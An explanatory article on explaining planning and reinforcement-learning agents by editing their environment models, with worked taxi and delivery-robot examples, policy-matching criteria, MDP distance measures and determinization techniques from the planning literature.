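# Explaining a planning agent by editing its model: determinized outcomes, relaxed preconditions and other transforms

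## What it means to explain a plan by editing the model

Explanation by model editing is a way to explain why a planning agent, a program or robot that chooses actions based on where they lead, did something an observer did not expect. Someone who has a formal description of the agent's surroundings changes one feature of it and recomputes what the agent would do. If the agent would now behave as the observer expected, the changed feature may be what the observer did not know about. *Reinforcement Learning Explainability via Model Transforms (Student Abstract)*, a two-page abstract by Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), named the method Reinforcement Learning Policy Explanation, and the same group developed it at length in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022). Reinforcement learning trains an agent through trial, error and reward. Most of the method's ingredients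 are older and come from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program computes a course of action from a written model.

### States, actions, plans and policies

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For a taxi it might record the square the taxi stands on, the fuel in its tank and whether the passenger is aboard. An action takes the agent from one state to another. Planners commonly write an action as a list of preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, together with its effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, use the classic form of this notation, STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. An action $o$ has a precondition list, an add list and a delete list, and carrying it out in a state $S$ gives

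$$Result(S, o) = (S \cup add(o)) \setminus del(o)$$

provided that everything in $pre(o)$ holds in $S$; otherwise the result is undefined. To pick up a passenger, the taxi must stand on the passenger's square. The action adds the fact that the passenger is in the taxi and deletes the fact that the passenger is waiting at the kerb.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Each action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is optimal when no other plan has a lower cost.

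An action can have more than one possible outcome, depending on chance. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) gives the example of an office robot whose attempt to move to the next location might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. A fixed list of four moves would bring this robot to a spot four moves away only about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). Otherwise, the list would run out before the robot arrived. The robot does better with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in, because it can then keep moving until it arrives.

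A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and rewards or costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. An optimal policy maximizes expected total reward or minimizes expected total cost. Classical planning is the special case in which every action has a single outcome and the agent knows its starting state. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a fixed plan can do as well as any policy in this case, because the agent learns nothing along the way that it couldn't have predicted.

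Boutilier and colleagues treat preconditions in an MDP mostly as a convenience, because the model can let the agent attempt any action in any state and use the transition probabilities to record that an attempt that can't succeed changes nothing. One model may therefore represent the fact that a taxi can't move with an empty tank as a precondition of moving, while another represents it as a row of probabilities, so anyone who wants to remove this fact has to know which form the modeller used.

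### Actor, observer and explainer

Finkelstein and colleagues describe three parties. The actor is the agent whose behaviour puzzles the observer. The observer, a person or another system, expected the actor to do particular things in particular states. The explainer tries to find out why the actor's behaviour differs from what the observer expected. It has a possibly incomplete or slightly wrong model of the environment, a statement of the observer's expectations, and a set of edits it may apply to the model. The actor and the explainer can be the same machine.

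The observer's question usually contains a contrast, whether stated or implied. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was, which explains why he robbed banks rather than something else but not why he robbed at all. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell this story in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. To find out how common such questions are when people look at plans, they showed 15 participants videos of plans from three domains and sorted the 168 questions the participants asked. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90% asked why the plan contained one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 cases, asked why an action was in the plan at all. Another 35 asked why the plan used one action rather than another in a given state.

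The study had only fifteen participants, and they already knew the models well. Newcomers may ask more about how a system works in general. Krarup and colleagues mention a drilling automation project in which users began with such general questions and asked about particular actions only once they trusted the model. Still, for the kind of question that most participants asked, the contrast specifies which behaviour the edited model has to produce.

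### A taxi that drives away from its passenger

Finkelstein and colleagues introduce their method with a taxi that sets off in the wrong direction. The taxi comes from Dietterich (2008), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Dietterich was studying how to split the taxi's job into subtasks, not how to explain its behavior. He added a fuel tank and a filling station because fuel makes the job harder to split. Even a simple subtask like driving to a given square then depends on how much fuel is left.

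Suppose the taxi has to deliver the passenger in as few actions as possible. Each move, pick-up, drop-off or refill counts as one action, and each move also burns 1 unit of fuel. The tank holds 12 units and now has 6. The fuel station is 2 moves to the west. The passenger is 2 squares to the east, but a wall stands in between, so the drive there takes 4 moves. The destination is 5 moves beyond the passenger. Any drive from the passenger to the station passes through the taxi's starting square.

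It drives west. The observer expected it to head east, towards the passenger.

The taxi goes west first because it would run out of fuel if it went east. Going east, it would reach the passenger with 2 units of fuel left, too few to cover the 5 moves to the destination or the 6 moves back to the station. Going west, it reaches the station with 4 units and refills to 12. It then needs 11 units: 2 to return to the start, 4 to reach the passenger and 5 to reach the destination. This leaves 1 unit. The plan takes 16 actions in total, consisting of 13 moves, one refill, one pick-up and one drop-off.

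The observer may not know about the wall, so the explainer removes it from the model and recomputes the taxi's behaviour. The drive to the passenger shrinks to 2 moves and the lowest-cost plan now costs 14, but the taxi still goes west. It can't drive straight to the passenger and on to the destination, because that takes 7 moves and it has only 6 units of fuel. It could fetch the passenger first and then refuel, reaching the station just as it runs out of fuel, but that plan costs 18.

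Next the explainer puts the wall back and removes the requirement that the taxi needs fuel to move. The taxi drives 4 moves east, picks up the passenger, drives 5 more and drops the passenger off, which takes 11 actions in total. Its first move is the one the observer expected.

| Model | Cheapest plan that refuels first | Cheapest plan that fetches the passenger first | Taxi's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
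| Original | 16 | none | towards the station |
| Wall removed | 14 | 18 | towards the station |
| Fuel requirement dropped | 16 | 11 | towards the passenger |

The explainer can conclude only that the observer may not know that the taxi needs fuel. Finkelstein and colleagues are just as cautious about their own example, and rightly so, if only because an observer who believed the tank was full would have expected the same plan at the same cost of 11. They also require the edit to mean something to the observer, which the numbers do not measure. A passenger can use the explanation "The taxi needs fuel, and you may not have known that." An edit that changed forty transition probabilities at once might reproduce the expected behaviour equally well without helping anyone understand the plan.

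They also conclude from the failure of the wall edit that the observer's ignorance of the walls is not the reason for the discrepancy. For the taxi above, this holds only in a narrow sense. Ignorance of the wall alone would not have led anyone who reasons correctly to expect an eastward start, but the observer may well be ignorant of the wall too. With 7 units in the tank instead of 6, removing the wall would have sent the taxi straight to the passenger, and the explainer would have had two edits that worked. Whether a feature of the environment explains an action depends on the rest of the environment, so the explainer has to recompute the behaviour after each edit and cannot judge by how much the cost changed.

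The phrase "anyone who reasons correctly" leaves out observers who make mistakes in their reasoning. Krarup and colleagues say a plan can puzzle a user for two reasons: the user's model differs from the planner's, or someone's reasoning falls short. An observer who knew about the tank, the wall and the station, but never added 4 and 5 and compared the sum with 6, would be as surprised as one who had never heard of fuel. The fuel edit would succeed in both cases, but telling the first observer that taxis need fuel would repeat a fact they already knew instead of giving them the sum they missed.

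### Where the edits come from

Researchers originally devised edits of this kind to make planning faster. Planning is hard in general (PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form), so a planner needs a quick way to estimate how far a state is from the goal. One way is to solve an easier version of the task and use the length of that solution as the estimate. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF, which won a top award at the AIPS-2000 planning competition, does this by ignoring the delete lists of all actions. Anything that becomes true then stays true, and a planner can find some plan for this easier task in polynomial time. The taxi that had 6 units of fuel still has 6 after every move, so the optimal plan has a cost of 11, which a planner can use as a quick underestimate of the true 16. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) credits this technique with the best running times then on record,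 on problems far larger than earlier general-purpose planners could manage. Edits that remove chance have a similar history. In *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), a study of planning for business processes, the planner turns every possible outcome of an uncertain action into a separate action, simply so that FF's estimate can run on the result unchanged.

Finkelstein and colleagues borrowed these edits from planning but changed what counts as success. In planning, a good edit makes the problem quick to solve and gives a good estimate, even if the edited world is absurd. Ignoring delete lists, for example, leaves the taxi on every square it has visited at the same time, which does not hurt FF's performance. An edit used for explanation must lead the actor to do what was expected, and absurdity matters because a person has to make sense of the result. A long record of speeding up planners is therefore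 no evidence that an edit explains anything. The planning literature does supply many well-defined edits, most of them stated in terms of named actions and facts.

The idea that a changed model can serve as an explanation predates 2022. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) describe two earlier forms. An "excuse" explains why a task has no solution. The program looks for a change to the starting facts that would make the task solvable, and gives that change as the reason for the failure. For example, there is no way into the room, but there would be if the door were unlocked. Model reconciliation starts from a plan that looks wrong to a person and corrects that person's model until the plan looks right. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite work from 2020 that explained the behaviour of an optimal planner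 by identifying preconditions the user had missed, in environments without chance. They went further by allowing chance, agents that learn, and edits of any kind.

People also edit planning models for purposes other than explanation. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys work that changes the actions, starting state or goals of a planning task. Much of that work is concerned with the task itself, and aims to make it solvable, find which change would allow a lower-cost plan, or redesign the environment so that an agent can no longer do something. A traffic authority also edits a model when it asks how a new road would affect congestion, but it hopes to build the road. Someone who drops the taxi's fuel requirement to explain its plan is not proposing a taxi that needs no fuel.

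### Why the observer was surprised, and how the agent decided

In the taxi example, the explainer finds a fact about the environment that the taxi's choice depends on. It doesn't show how the taxi gets from that fact to a westward move. The taxi may search through routes, or look up values in a table that it filled in over thousands of practice runs. Two taxis that choose their moves in entirely different ways will produce identical rows in the table above as long as each finds the optimal behaviour in each model.

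Researchers in explainable planning have for some time distinguished explanations of the solving procedure from explanations in terms of the problem description. Chakraborti and colleagues call the first algorithm-based and the second model-based. They match the first with people who develop or debug the algorithm and want to see its steps, and the second with people who have to live with the plan and mostly want to know what in the problem led to it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) distinguishes the "how" of a decision from its "why", which lies in the knowledge behind the decision. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) repeats the division and places most work in the field on the model-based side. Krarup and colleagues edit the model and leave the planner alone, so their approach works with any planner, but they acknowledge that for the same reason their explanations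 cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead investigates the planning process itself, in an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without an explicit model of the game. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's plan from its internal activity. By changing that activity in levels with a shortcut available, they made the agent form and carry out worse plans than it otherwise would. They edited the agent and left the puzzle unchanged, which is the reverse of what the explainer does in the taxi example.

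The separation is not perfect, because an actor's behaviour in edited environments carries some information about its internal workings. Suppose a taxi follows a fixed rule of refuelling whenever its tank is half full or less. In the original model it drives west like the others. If the explainer removes the fuel requirement, the taxi still drives west, because its gauge still reads 6. An explainer who recomputes the behaviour with the actor's own algorithm, as Finkelstein and colleagues do, will see that the edit does not change the route. An explainer who uses an ideal planner instead will wrongly report that the need for fuel accounts for the detour, which this taxi would have made anyway. Finkelstein and colleagues avoid the case by assuming an actor that maximises its reward.

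*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a much stronger result of this type. An experimenter who knows an agent's goals changes its environment one variable at a time or hides some of its observations, tells the agent what has changed each time, and records the policy it responds with. If every response is close to optimal, then under certain regularity assumptions the responses together determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's goals, and the error goes to zero as the responses approach the optimum. Behaviour alone can therefore reveal what an agent's model of the world contains, but not how the agent computes an action from it. The theorem requires near-optimal responses to a whole family of changes, far more than three models of a taxi provide. Finkelstein and colleagues also retrain the actor in each edited environment, either from scratch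 or, to save time, from the policy it had already learned. They therefore compare the observer's expectation with a newly trained policy, which may differ from the one that puzzled the observer.

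## Writing down the expected behaviour and what counts as a match

An explainer can test an edit only if someone has written down what the observer expected and settled what counts as agreement. Finkelstein and colleagues do both in a formal problem whose input has four parts:

$$R = \langle M, \mathcal{A}, \tilde{\pi}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

- $M$ is an MDP that represents the environment, possibly inaccurately.
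- $\mathcal{A}$ is the actor, written as a procedure (in practice a learning algorithm) that takes a model and returns a policy.
- $\tilde{\pi}$ is the anticipated policy, the actions the observer expected.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is a finite set of transforms, each of which turns one MDP into another.

The actor has to be a procedure because the explainer needs to determine what it would do in models where the actor has never been run, and a record of its behaviour in $M$ doesn't contain that.

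The explainer looks for a sequence of transforms that makes the actor's policy in the edited model satisfy the anticipated policy. No other sequence that achieves this may leave the model closer to the original. Both "satisfy" and "closer" need a definition.

### An expectation that covers only some states

A taxi can be in 650 states if it moves on a grid of 25 squares, has a fuel gauge that reads from 0 to 12, and has a passenger who is either waiting or aboard. No observer has expectations about all of them, so the anticipated policy may be partial, meaning it gives an action for only some states. In their earlier two-page version, Finkelstein and colleagues let the observer supply a set of partial policies, which suits an observer who would have accepted either of two routes. The full paper uses a single partial policy and mentions the set as an extension.

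In their experiments, a program rather than a person produced the anticipated policy, by removing some facts from the model and computing the best behaviour for what was left. An expectation produced this way always comes from sound reasoning about a faulty model. A real observer may also expect something that no edit on the list would make the actor do.

### When two policies match

An edited model can have different states and actions from the original, so the explainer needs a way to translate between them. A state mapping $\phi$ gives each original state its counterpart, and an action mapping $\psi$ does the same for actions. The actor's new policy $\pi'$ satisfies $\tilde{\pi}$ if, for every state $s$ that $\tilde{\pi}$ covers, $\pi'$ has an action for $\phi(s)$ and

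$$\psi(\tilde{\pi}(s)) = \pi'(\phi(s))$$

The explainer translates the state, looks up what the actor does in the translated state, and compares that action with the translation of the expected action. If there are several edits in a row, the explainer applies their mappings one after another.

The mappings can determine the result before the actor has learned anything. Suppose an edit deletes the fuel gauge from the state description. The observer expected the taxi to drive east from a certain square with a full tank and west from the same square with a nearly empty one. The edited model represents both situations as one state, so no deterministic policy in it can satisfy the expectation.

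A full example is the taxi that refuels before it fetches its passenger. The explainer moves the filling station onto the passenger's square. This edit doesn't rename any states or actions, so both mappings leave them unchanged. The observer's expectation covers five states.

| Covered state | Fuel left | Observer expects | Actor does in the edited model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | drive towards passenger | drive towards passenger | yes |
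| After 1 move | 5 | drive towards passenger | drive towards passenger | yes |
| After 2 moves | 4 | drive towards passenger | drive towards passenger | yes |
| After 3 moves | 3 | drive towards passenger | drive towards passenger | yes |
| At the passenger's square | 2 | pick up | refuel | no |

The satisfaction ratio is the fraction of covered states in which the policies agree. Here it is 4/5, or 0.8. Policy satisfaction requires a ratio of 1, so the edit fails.

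It fails only because of how the actor broke a tie, though. Picking up the passenger first and refuelling afterwards would also have taken 12 actions. An actor that chose that order would score 1, and the same edit would pass. The definition compares the names of actions and ignores how good they are. A test that accepted the expected action whenever it was among the best available would not depend on how ties are broken.

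The number of states the expectation covers also matters. If the observer had said only that the taxi should start eastward, moving the station and dropping the fuel requirement would both pass. The table could include a sixth state, in which the passenger is aboard, 2 units of fuel are left, and the observer expects the taxi to drive on to the destination. The taxi does this if the fuel requirement is dropped, but if the station is moved it has to refuel first, because the drive takes 5 units. Covering more states separates the two edits, but it also adds states that the agent may rarely visit once the model has changed, and a learned policy can be poor where the agent has had little practice.

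Finkelstein and colleagues call the demand for a full match restrictive and suggest looking for transforms that come as close as possible to the expectation. The ratio would be the obvious measure of closeness, but it gives every covered state the same weight, so an edit can score 0.8 and still miss the one action the observer asked about. Their text defines the ratio as a share of states, while the caption of a results plot describes it as the share of test instances for which the search found a satisfying policy. Ten instances that each reach 0.8 would average 0.8 under the first definition and score 0 under the second.

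Some learning algorithms produce stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. The equation above compares single actions, so a stochastic policy must first be converted into a deterministic one, for instance by taking the most probable action in each state. This conversion can exaggerate a small change. If the taxi starts eastward 49% of the time in the original model and 51% in the edited one, the conversion turns "west" into "east" and the edit passes, although the taxi's behaviour has barely changed.

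### Any policy can be made to satisfy any other

Finkelstein and colleagues warn that, for any two policies, there are state and action mappings under which one satisfies the other. The crudest example merges all actions into a single action, so whatever the taxi does matches the action the observer expected, and the ratio is 1.

Keeping the original names doesn't remove the problem if a transform may be any function from MDPs to MDPs. A transform could set every reward to zero, then penalize the taxi whenever it does anything but the expected action in a covered state. The taxi's highest possible total reward would then be 0, which it could get only by doing what the observer expected. The resulting explanation would be that the taxi would have gone east if it had been penalized for going anywhere else.

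Research on neural networks has the same difficulty. In causal abstraction, researchers claim that a network carries out an algorithm if changing the network's internal activity changes its output as the algorithm predicts. To test this, they need a mapping between parts of the activity and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex. They also obtained perfect matches on a language task from networks with random, untrained weights.

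Restricting the mappings helps but does not prevent all spurious matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A simple linear mapping can tie this neuron to the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are". An experimenter who uses the mapping will then wrongly conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb. They found similar spurious matches in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

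Finkelstein and colleagues rely on two safeguards. The explainer may use only transforms from the fixed set $\mathcal{T}$, which should contain edits that mean something to the observer, and among those that work it must prefer the one that changes the model least. The fixed set is the more important safeguard, because the distance only ranks the edits that pass and the definition sets no upper limit on it. If the system of fines were in the set and nothing else worked, the explainer would have to choose it.

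Even if every edit is sensible, some combinations may match an expectation by luck when it covers only a few states. A list of 20 edits, applied up to three at a time, gives an explainer 1,350 combinations to try. Finkelstein and colleagues also have not shown that their edits mean anything to people, which they call an assumption in the two-page version and plan to test on human users.

Which items belong on the list also depends on how the observer wants to use the answer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) presents a method that shows users how the environment would have had to differ for the agent to take another path, partly so that they can physically change it. Someone who wants to change the environment can use the explanation that a nearer filling station would have helped, but not the explanation that a taxi needing no fuel would have.

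### How far an edit moves the model

The simplest distance is the number of edits. Researchers in model reconciliation use a similar count. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines a minimal complete explanation as one with the fewest "unit feature changes" to the observer's model. Finkelstein and colleagues count edits in their experiments and add that this makes sense only if each edit is atomic, meaning that it changes a single element of the model, such as the transition probabilities of one action. Otherwise the whole system of fines would count as one edit.

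A count ignores the size of each change. Lowering a robot's chance of a successful move from 90% to 89% is one edit, and so is lowering it to zero. Distances that compare the numbers in the two models can tell these apart. Song, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, build on an older measure called the bisimulation metric and first define a distance between a state $s$ of one model and a state $s'$ of the other:

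$$d(s,s') = \max_{a} \big\{ |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + c\, W_d\big(P_1(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_2(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \big\}$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second, $W_d$, is the least effort needed to turn one set of outcome probabilities into the other, where moving a unit of probability between two states takes effort equal to the distance between them. The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Because $d$ appears on both sides, a program starts with all distances at zero and repeats the calculation until they converge.

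The state distances still have to be combined into one distance between models, and the result depends heavily on the method. Song and colleagues compare two four-square mazes that differ only in that one has an obstacle on one square. If they take the largest distance from any state to its nearest counterpart (the Hausdorff distance), the mazes are 20 apart. If they give all states in a maze equal weight and match them up to minimise the average distance (the Kantorovich distance), the mazes are 8.75 apart. Counting edits would put them 1 apart. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses the distance between the two starting states, so a change to a part of the environment that the agent can never reach does not affect the result.

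These figures are on different scales, but this does no harm because the explainer needs only an order. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, note that a distance between tasks need not be a metric in the mathematical sense as long as it ranks them. They also survey distances that compare what agents learn in the two tasks, including their policies. Such a distance would suit an explainer poorly because it would penalise an edit for changing the actor's behaviour, which every successful edit must do.

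The bisimulation approach has a milder form of the same fault. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when $c$ equals the discount factor $\gamma$, the rate at which later rewards lose weight, the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their optimal values:

$$|V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$$

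With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 per action, dropping the taxi's fuel requirement lowers the cost from the starting state from about 14.9 to 10.5, so the two starting states are at least 4.4 apart. Removing the wall lowers the cost only to 13.1, which puts the starting states at least 1.7 apart. Removing a fact that greatly affects the cost can therefore never count as a small edit. That is reasonable in transfer learning, where Song and colleagues found that experience from a solved maze helped less in a new one as the Kantorovich distance grew. It is a strange rule for explanations, because telling a passenger that taxis need fuel takes one sentence, however much that fact affects the cost.

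A count of edits is closer to the amount the observer has to be told, and it adds up over a sequence of edits. Finkelstein and colleagues need an additive distance to guarantee that their search finds the smallest explanation. However, the count depends on how the modeller wrote the actions down. Dropping the fuel condition on movement takes one edit if "move" is a single action with a direction to fill in, but four if north, south, east and west are separate actions. A bisimulation distance is the same either way because the resulting environment is the same.

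In the experiments, each edit changed a single action or variable and the search stopped at three edits, so it could not find an explanation that needed four. Editing actions separately may also produce an explanation that gives only part of the fact. Suppose the taxi's destination lies due east of the passenger. The taxi uses its last unit of fuel on the way there, with three eastward moves still to go, so dropping the fuel condition from "east" alone is enough to make it fetch the passenger first. An explainer that minimises the number of edits would then tell the passenger only that the taxi needs fuel to drive east. A modeller can avoid this by writing the edits for "move" in general, which is also how a person would state the fact.

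## Removing chance: most-likely-outcome and all-outcomes edits

An agent that plans for bad luck often does things that look wasteful to someone who doesn't. It may take a long way round to avoid a small risk, or carry a spare part it will probably never use. To find out whether chance explains a puzzling choice, an explainer can edit the model so that every action has only one possible result, then recompute what the agent would do. Planning researchers call this kind of edit a determinization. It comes in several forms, which can lead to quite different behaviour in the same environment.

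### Keeping one outcome or keeping all of them

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, write an action as a precondition, a cost and a list of possible effects with their probabilities:

$$a = \langle prec,\ cost,\ [p_1 : e_1, \dots, p_m : e_m] \rangle$$

A single-outcome determinization picks one effect $e_i$ from the list and makes it certain:

$$a' = \langle prec,\ cost,\ [1 : e_i] \rangle$$

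The most-likely-outcome determinization picks the most probable effect. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) mentions an alternative rule that keeps the effect that makes the most facts true.

The all-outcomes determinization keeps every effect but turns each into an action of its own:

$$a_i = \langle prec,\ cost,\ [1 : e_i] \rangle \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

The agent may choose any of these actions, so it can choose which outcome occurs. If the original action was rolling a die, the edited model has six actions, one of which always rolls a six.

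This complicates the comparison with the observer's expectation. The formal test for a match maps each expected action to one action in the edited model, but "roll the die" now has six counterparts. Planners that use the all-outcomes edit record which original action each new one came from, because they must execute the original action in the real environment. An explainer can use the same record to translate the agent's choice back before comparing it with what the observer expected.

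### A road, a bridge and a lift

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a house on a hill. The road always costs 9. A footbridge leads to a shorter path that costs 4, but with probability 0.2 the robot falls into the stream, and getting from there to the house costs another 40. A lift costs 1 per try and works with probability 0.1. A failed try leaves the robot where it was.

The expected cost of the bridge is 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 12. The lift takes ten tries on average, so its expected cost is 10. The robot takes the road.

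| Model | Road | Bridge | Lift | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 9 | 12 | 10 | road |
| Most-likely-outcome | 9 | 4 | never works | bridge |
| All-outcomes | 9 | 4 | 1 | lift |

Under the most-likely-outcome edit, crossing the bridge always keeps the robot dry and pressing the lift button never does anything, because those are the most likely results. The all-outcomes edit gives the robot an action that costs 1 and always takes it to the top.

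If the observer expected the robot to take the bridge, the most-likely-outcome edit produces a match. The match suggests that the observer either didn't know the robot could fall or knew but ignored the possibility. If the observer also had a view on what the robot should do after a fall, the explainer can rule out that they didn't know.

An observer who expected the robot to take the lift matches the all-outcomes model, in which the agent can choose how each action turns out. Few people would say they believed that, and the observer more likely thinks the lift is in good order. A single-outcome edit that keeps only the lift's success can represent this belief, and the robot again takes the lift at a cost of 1. To tell the two beliefs apart, the explainer needs a task in which the lucky plan uses different outcomes of the same action, such as a board game where the player needs a six and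 then a one. No single-outcome edit that treats every roll alike can produce that plan.

The explainer can also edit only the bridge and leave the lift unchanged. Under either edit, the robot then crosses the bridge at a cost of 4, because the all-outcomes edit only adds a second action that always ends in the stream, which the robot has no reason to take. An observer's expectation about the bridge therefore can't show which of the two mistakes the observer made. An expectation about the lift can, because the lift's useful outcome is the unlikely one. A match between the edited model's plan and the observer's expectation about the bridge also doesn't show that the mistake was about chance, since lowering the extra cost of the fall from 40 to anything below 25 would make the bridge the best choice too.

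Observers are sometimes also surprised when an agent takes a risk they expected it to avoid. Suppose the chance of a fall is only 0.1. The bridge then has an expected cost of 8, so the robot crosses it, but the observer expected it to take the road. The most-likely-outcome edit still leads to the bridge and the all-outcomes edit still leads to the lift, so neither explains the surprise. A single-outcome edit that keeps only the fall does explain it, because it raises the cost of the bridge to 44 and sends the robot to the road, which suggests that the observer probably overestimates the risk.

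The most likely outcome can also depend on how the modeller lists the outcomes. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.3 and fails in seven different ways, each with probability 0.1. The most-likely-outcome edit makes it succeed every time, although it fails 70% of the time in the original model. If the modeller had listed the seven failures as a single outcome, the same edit would make the action always fail. If the first edited model produced the behaviour an observer expected, the explainer could not say that the observer had overlooked a rare failure, because failure is not rare here.

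### How far the edited costs can be from the true ones

The optimal cost in the all-outcomes model is never higher than the optimal expected cost in the true model. The proof relies on the definition of an all-outcomes determinization in *A Polynomial All Outcome Determinization for Probabilistic Planning* (Keller and Eyerich, 2011), which requires every trajectory of the original task to have a counterpart with the same cost. A trajectory is a sequence of actions, with particular outcomes, that leads from the start to the goal.

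Take an optimal policy in the true model and suppose that it is certain to reach the goal eventually. Each run of this policy is a trajectory $\tau$ with some probability $P(\tau)$, and the policy's expected cost $V^*$ is the average cost of these trajectories. At least one of them costs no more than the average. The all-outcomes model contains this trajectory as an ordinary plan, since the agent can select each of its outcomes. The best plan in that model, with cost $V_{all}$, is at least as cheap:

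$$V_{all} \le \min_{\tau} cost(\tau) \le \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, cost(\tau) = V^*$$

For the robot, the luckiest trajectory is a lift that works at the first try, and the two costs are 1 and 9.

The most-likely-outcome model gives no such guarantee. Its optimal cost for the robot is 4, which is too low. If the lift worked with probability 0.4, its expected cost would be 2.5 and it would be the robot's best choice. But failure would still be the more likely outcome, so the lift would never work in the edited model and the optimal cost would still be 4, which is now too high. If the lift were the only way up, the edited model would have no solution. If the lift worked slightly more than half the time, it would always work in the edited model.

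A very inaccurate cost estimate can still lead to a good decision. A robot that plans in the all-outcomes model keeps trying the lift in the real environment, at an average cost of 10. A robot that plans in the most-likely-outcome model crosses the bridge at a cost of 12, even though its estimate of 4 was closer to the true optimum.

### Allowing for a few mishaps

Neither determinization represents how people often plan a journey, allowing for one thing to go wrong but not five. Pineda and Zilberstein's reduced models are a family of edits that can represent this. The modeller sorts each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which can happen any number of times, and exceptions, which can happen at most $k$ times in total on the way to the goal.

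The edited model adds a counter $j$ to every state to track how many more exceptions it allows, starting at $k$. While $j$ is above zero, every outcome has its true probability, and each exception lowers $j$ by one. When $j$ reaches zero, exceptions become impossible and the model rescales the probabilities of the primary outcomes so that they add up to 1. With one primary outcome per action and $k = 0$, this is a single-outcome determinization. If that primary outcome is also the most likely one, the determinization is the most-likely-outcome edit.

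Raising $k$ from 0 to 1 sends the robot back to the road. The exceptions are now falling off the bridge and getting a working lift. The model allows one fall, so the bridge costs 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 12. A failed try at the lift is a primary outcome and doesn't change the counter, so the robot can keep trying until it gets the one success the model allows. The lift's cost $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9V$, which gives 10. All three costs equal those in the true model, because no way up the hill involves more than one exception.

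This lets the explainer describe more precisely what the observer overlooked. Suppose a car takes a detour to pick up a second spare tyre, and the observer expected it to make do with one. If the car skips the detour in the model with $k = 1$ but takes it with $k = 2$, the observer may have allowed for one puncture but not two. In that case, telling the observer that tyres can burst would not help, because they already know it.

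The choice of primary outcomes matters as much as $k$. Someone who thinks of lifts as things that normally work would treat success as the primary outcome and each failure as an exception. With up to $k$ failures allowed, the lift costs

$$1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^k = 10\,(1 - 0.9^{k+1})$$

This first exceeds the road's cost of 9 when $k = 21$, so the observer would have to allow for 21 failures before expecting the road. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) note in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that one can construct cases where a larger $k$ leads to worse plans.

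A modeller can also keep $k$ at 0 and allow each action more than one primary outcome. In their 2019 paper, Pineda and Zilberstein tested this on a simulated race car that sometimes slips, so that an attempt to speed up or slow down has no effect or goes partly wrong. They compared the cost of reaching the finish line with the optimal cost on three tracks. Planning with the best single-outcome determinization gave a cost 9% above the optimum on the smallest track and 49% above it on the largest. With two primary outcomes per action, these figures fell to 5% and 12%.

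The all-outcomes edit roughly doubled the cost on every track. When the driver leaves the speed unchanged, there is a small chance that the car will accelerate in some direction anyway. Because the edit lets the planner choose which outcome occurs, the planner may never accelerate deliberately and may steer entirely by these accidental accelerations. People wouldn't expect a driver to do this, so the edit would be a poor guide to their expectations.

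### Determinized agents in the planning competitions

The planning competitions of the 2000s show how agents behave when they actually plan in these models. Most entrants in the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004, solved MDPs, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities when it planned. Yoon and colleagues describe it as a strawman with obvious shortcomings and call its success surprising.

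FF-Replan determinizes the task and gives the result to the classical planner FF. It follows FF's plan until it reaches an unexpected state, then makes a new plan from that state in the same determinized model. The version that won used the most-likely-outcome edit. Yoon and colleagues later built an all-outcomes version and ran it on the same problems. Each planner had a total of 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at a problem.

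| Problem from 2004 | What can happen | Successes with most-likely-outcome | Successes with all-outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ztravel | finishing any action takes a step that rarely succeeds | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| toh (Tower of Hanoi) | moving two discs at once may make the goal unreachable | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| exploding-block | putting down a block may destroy what is under it | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
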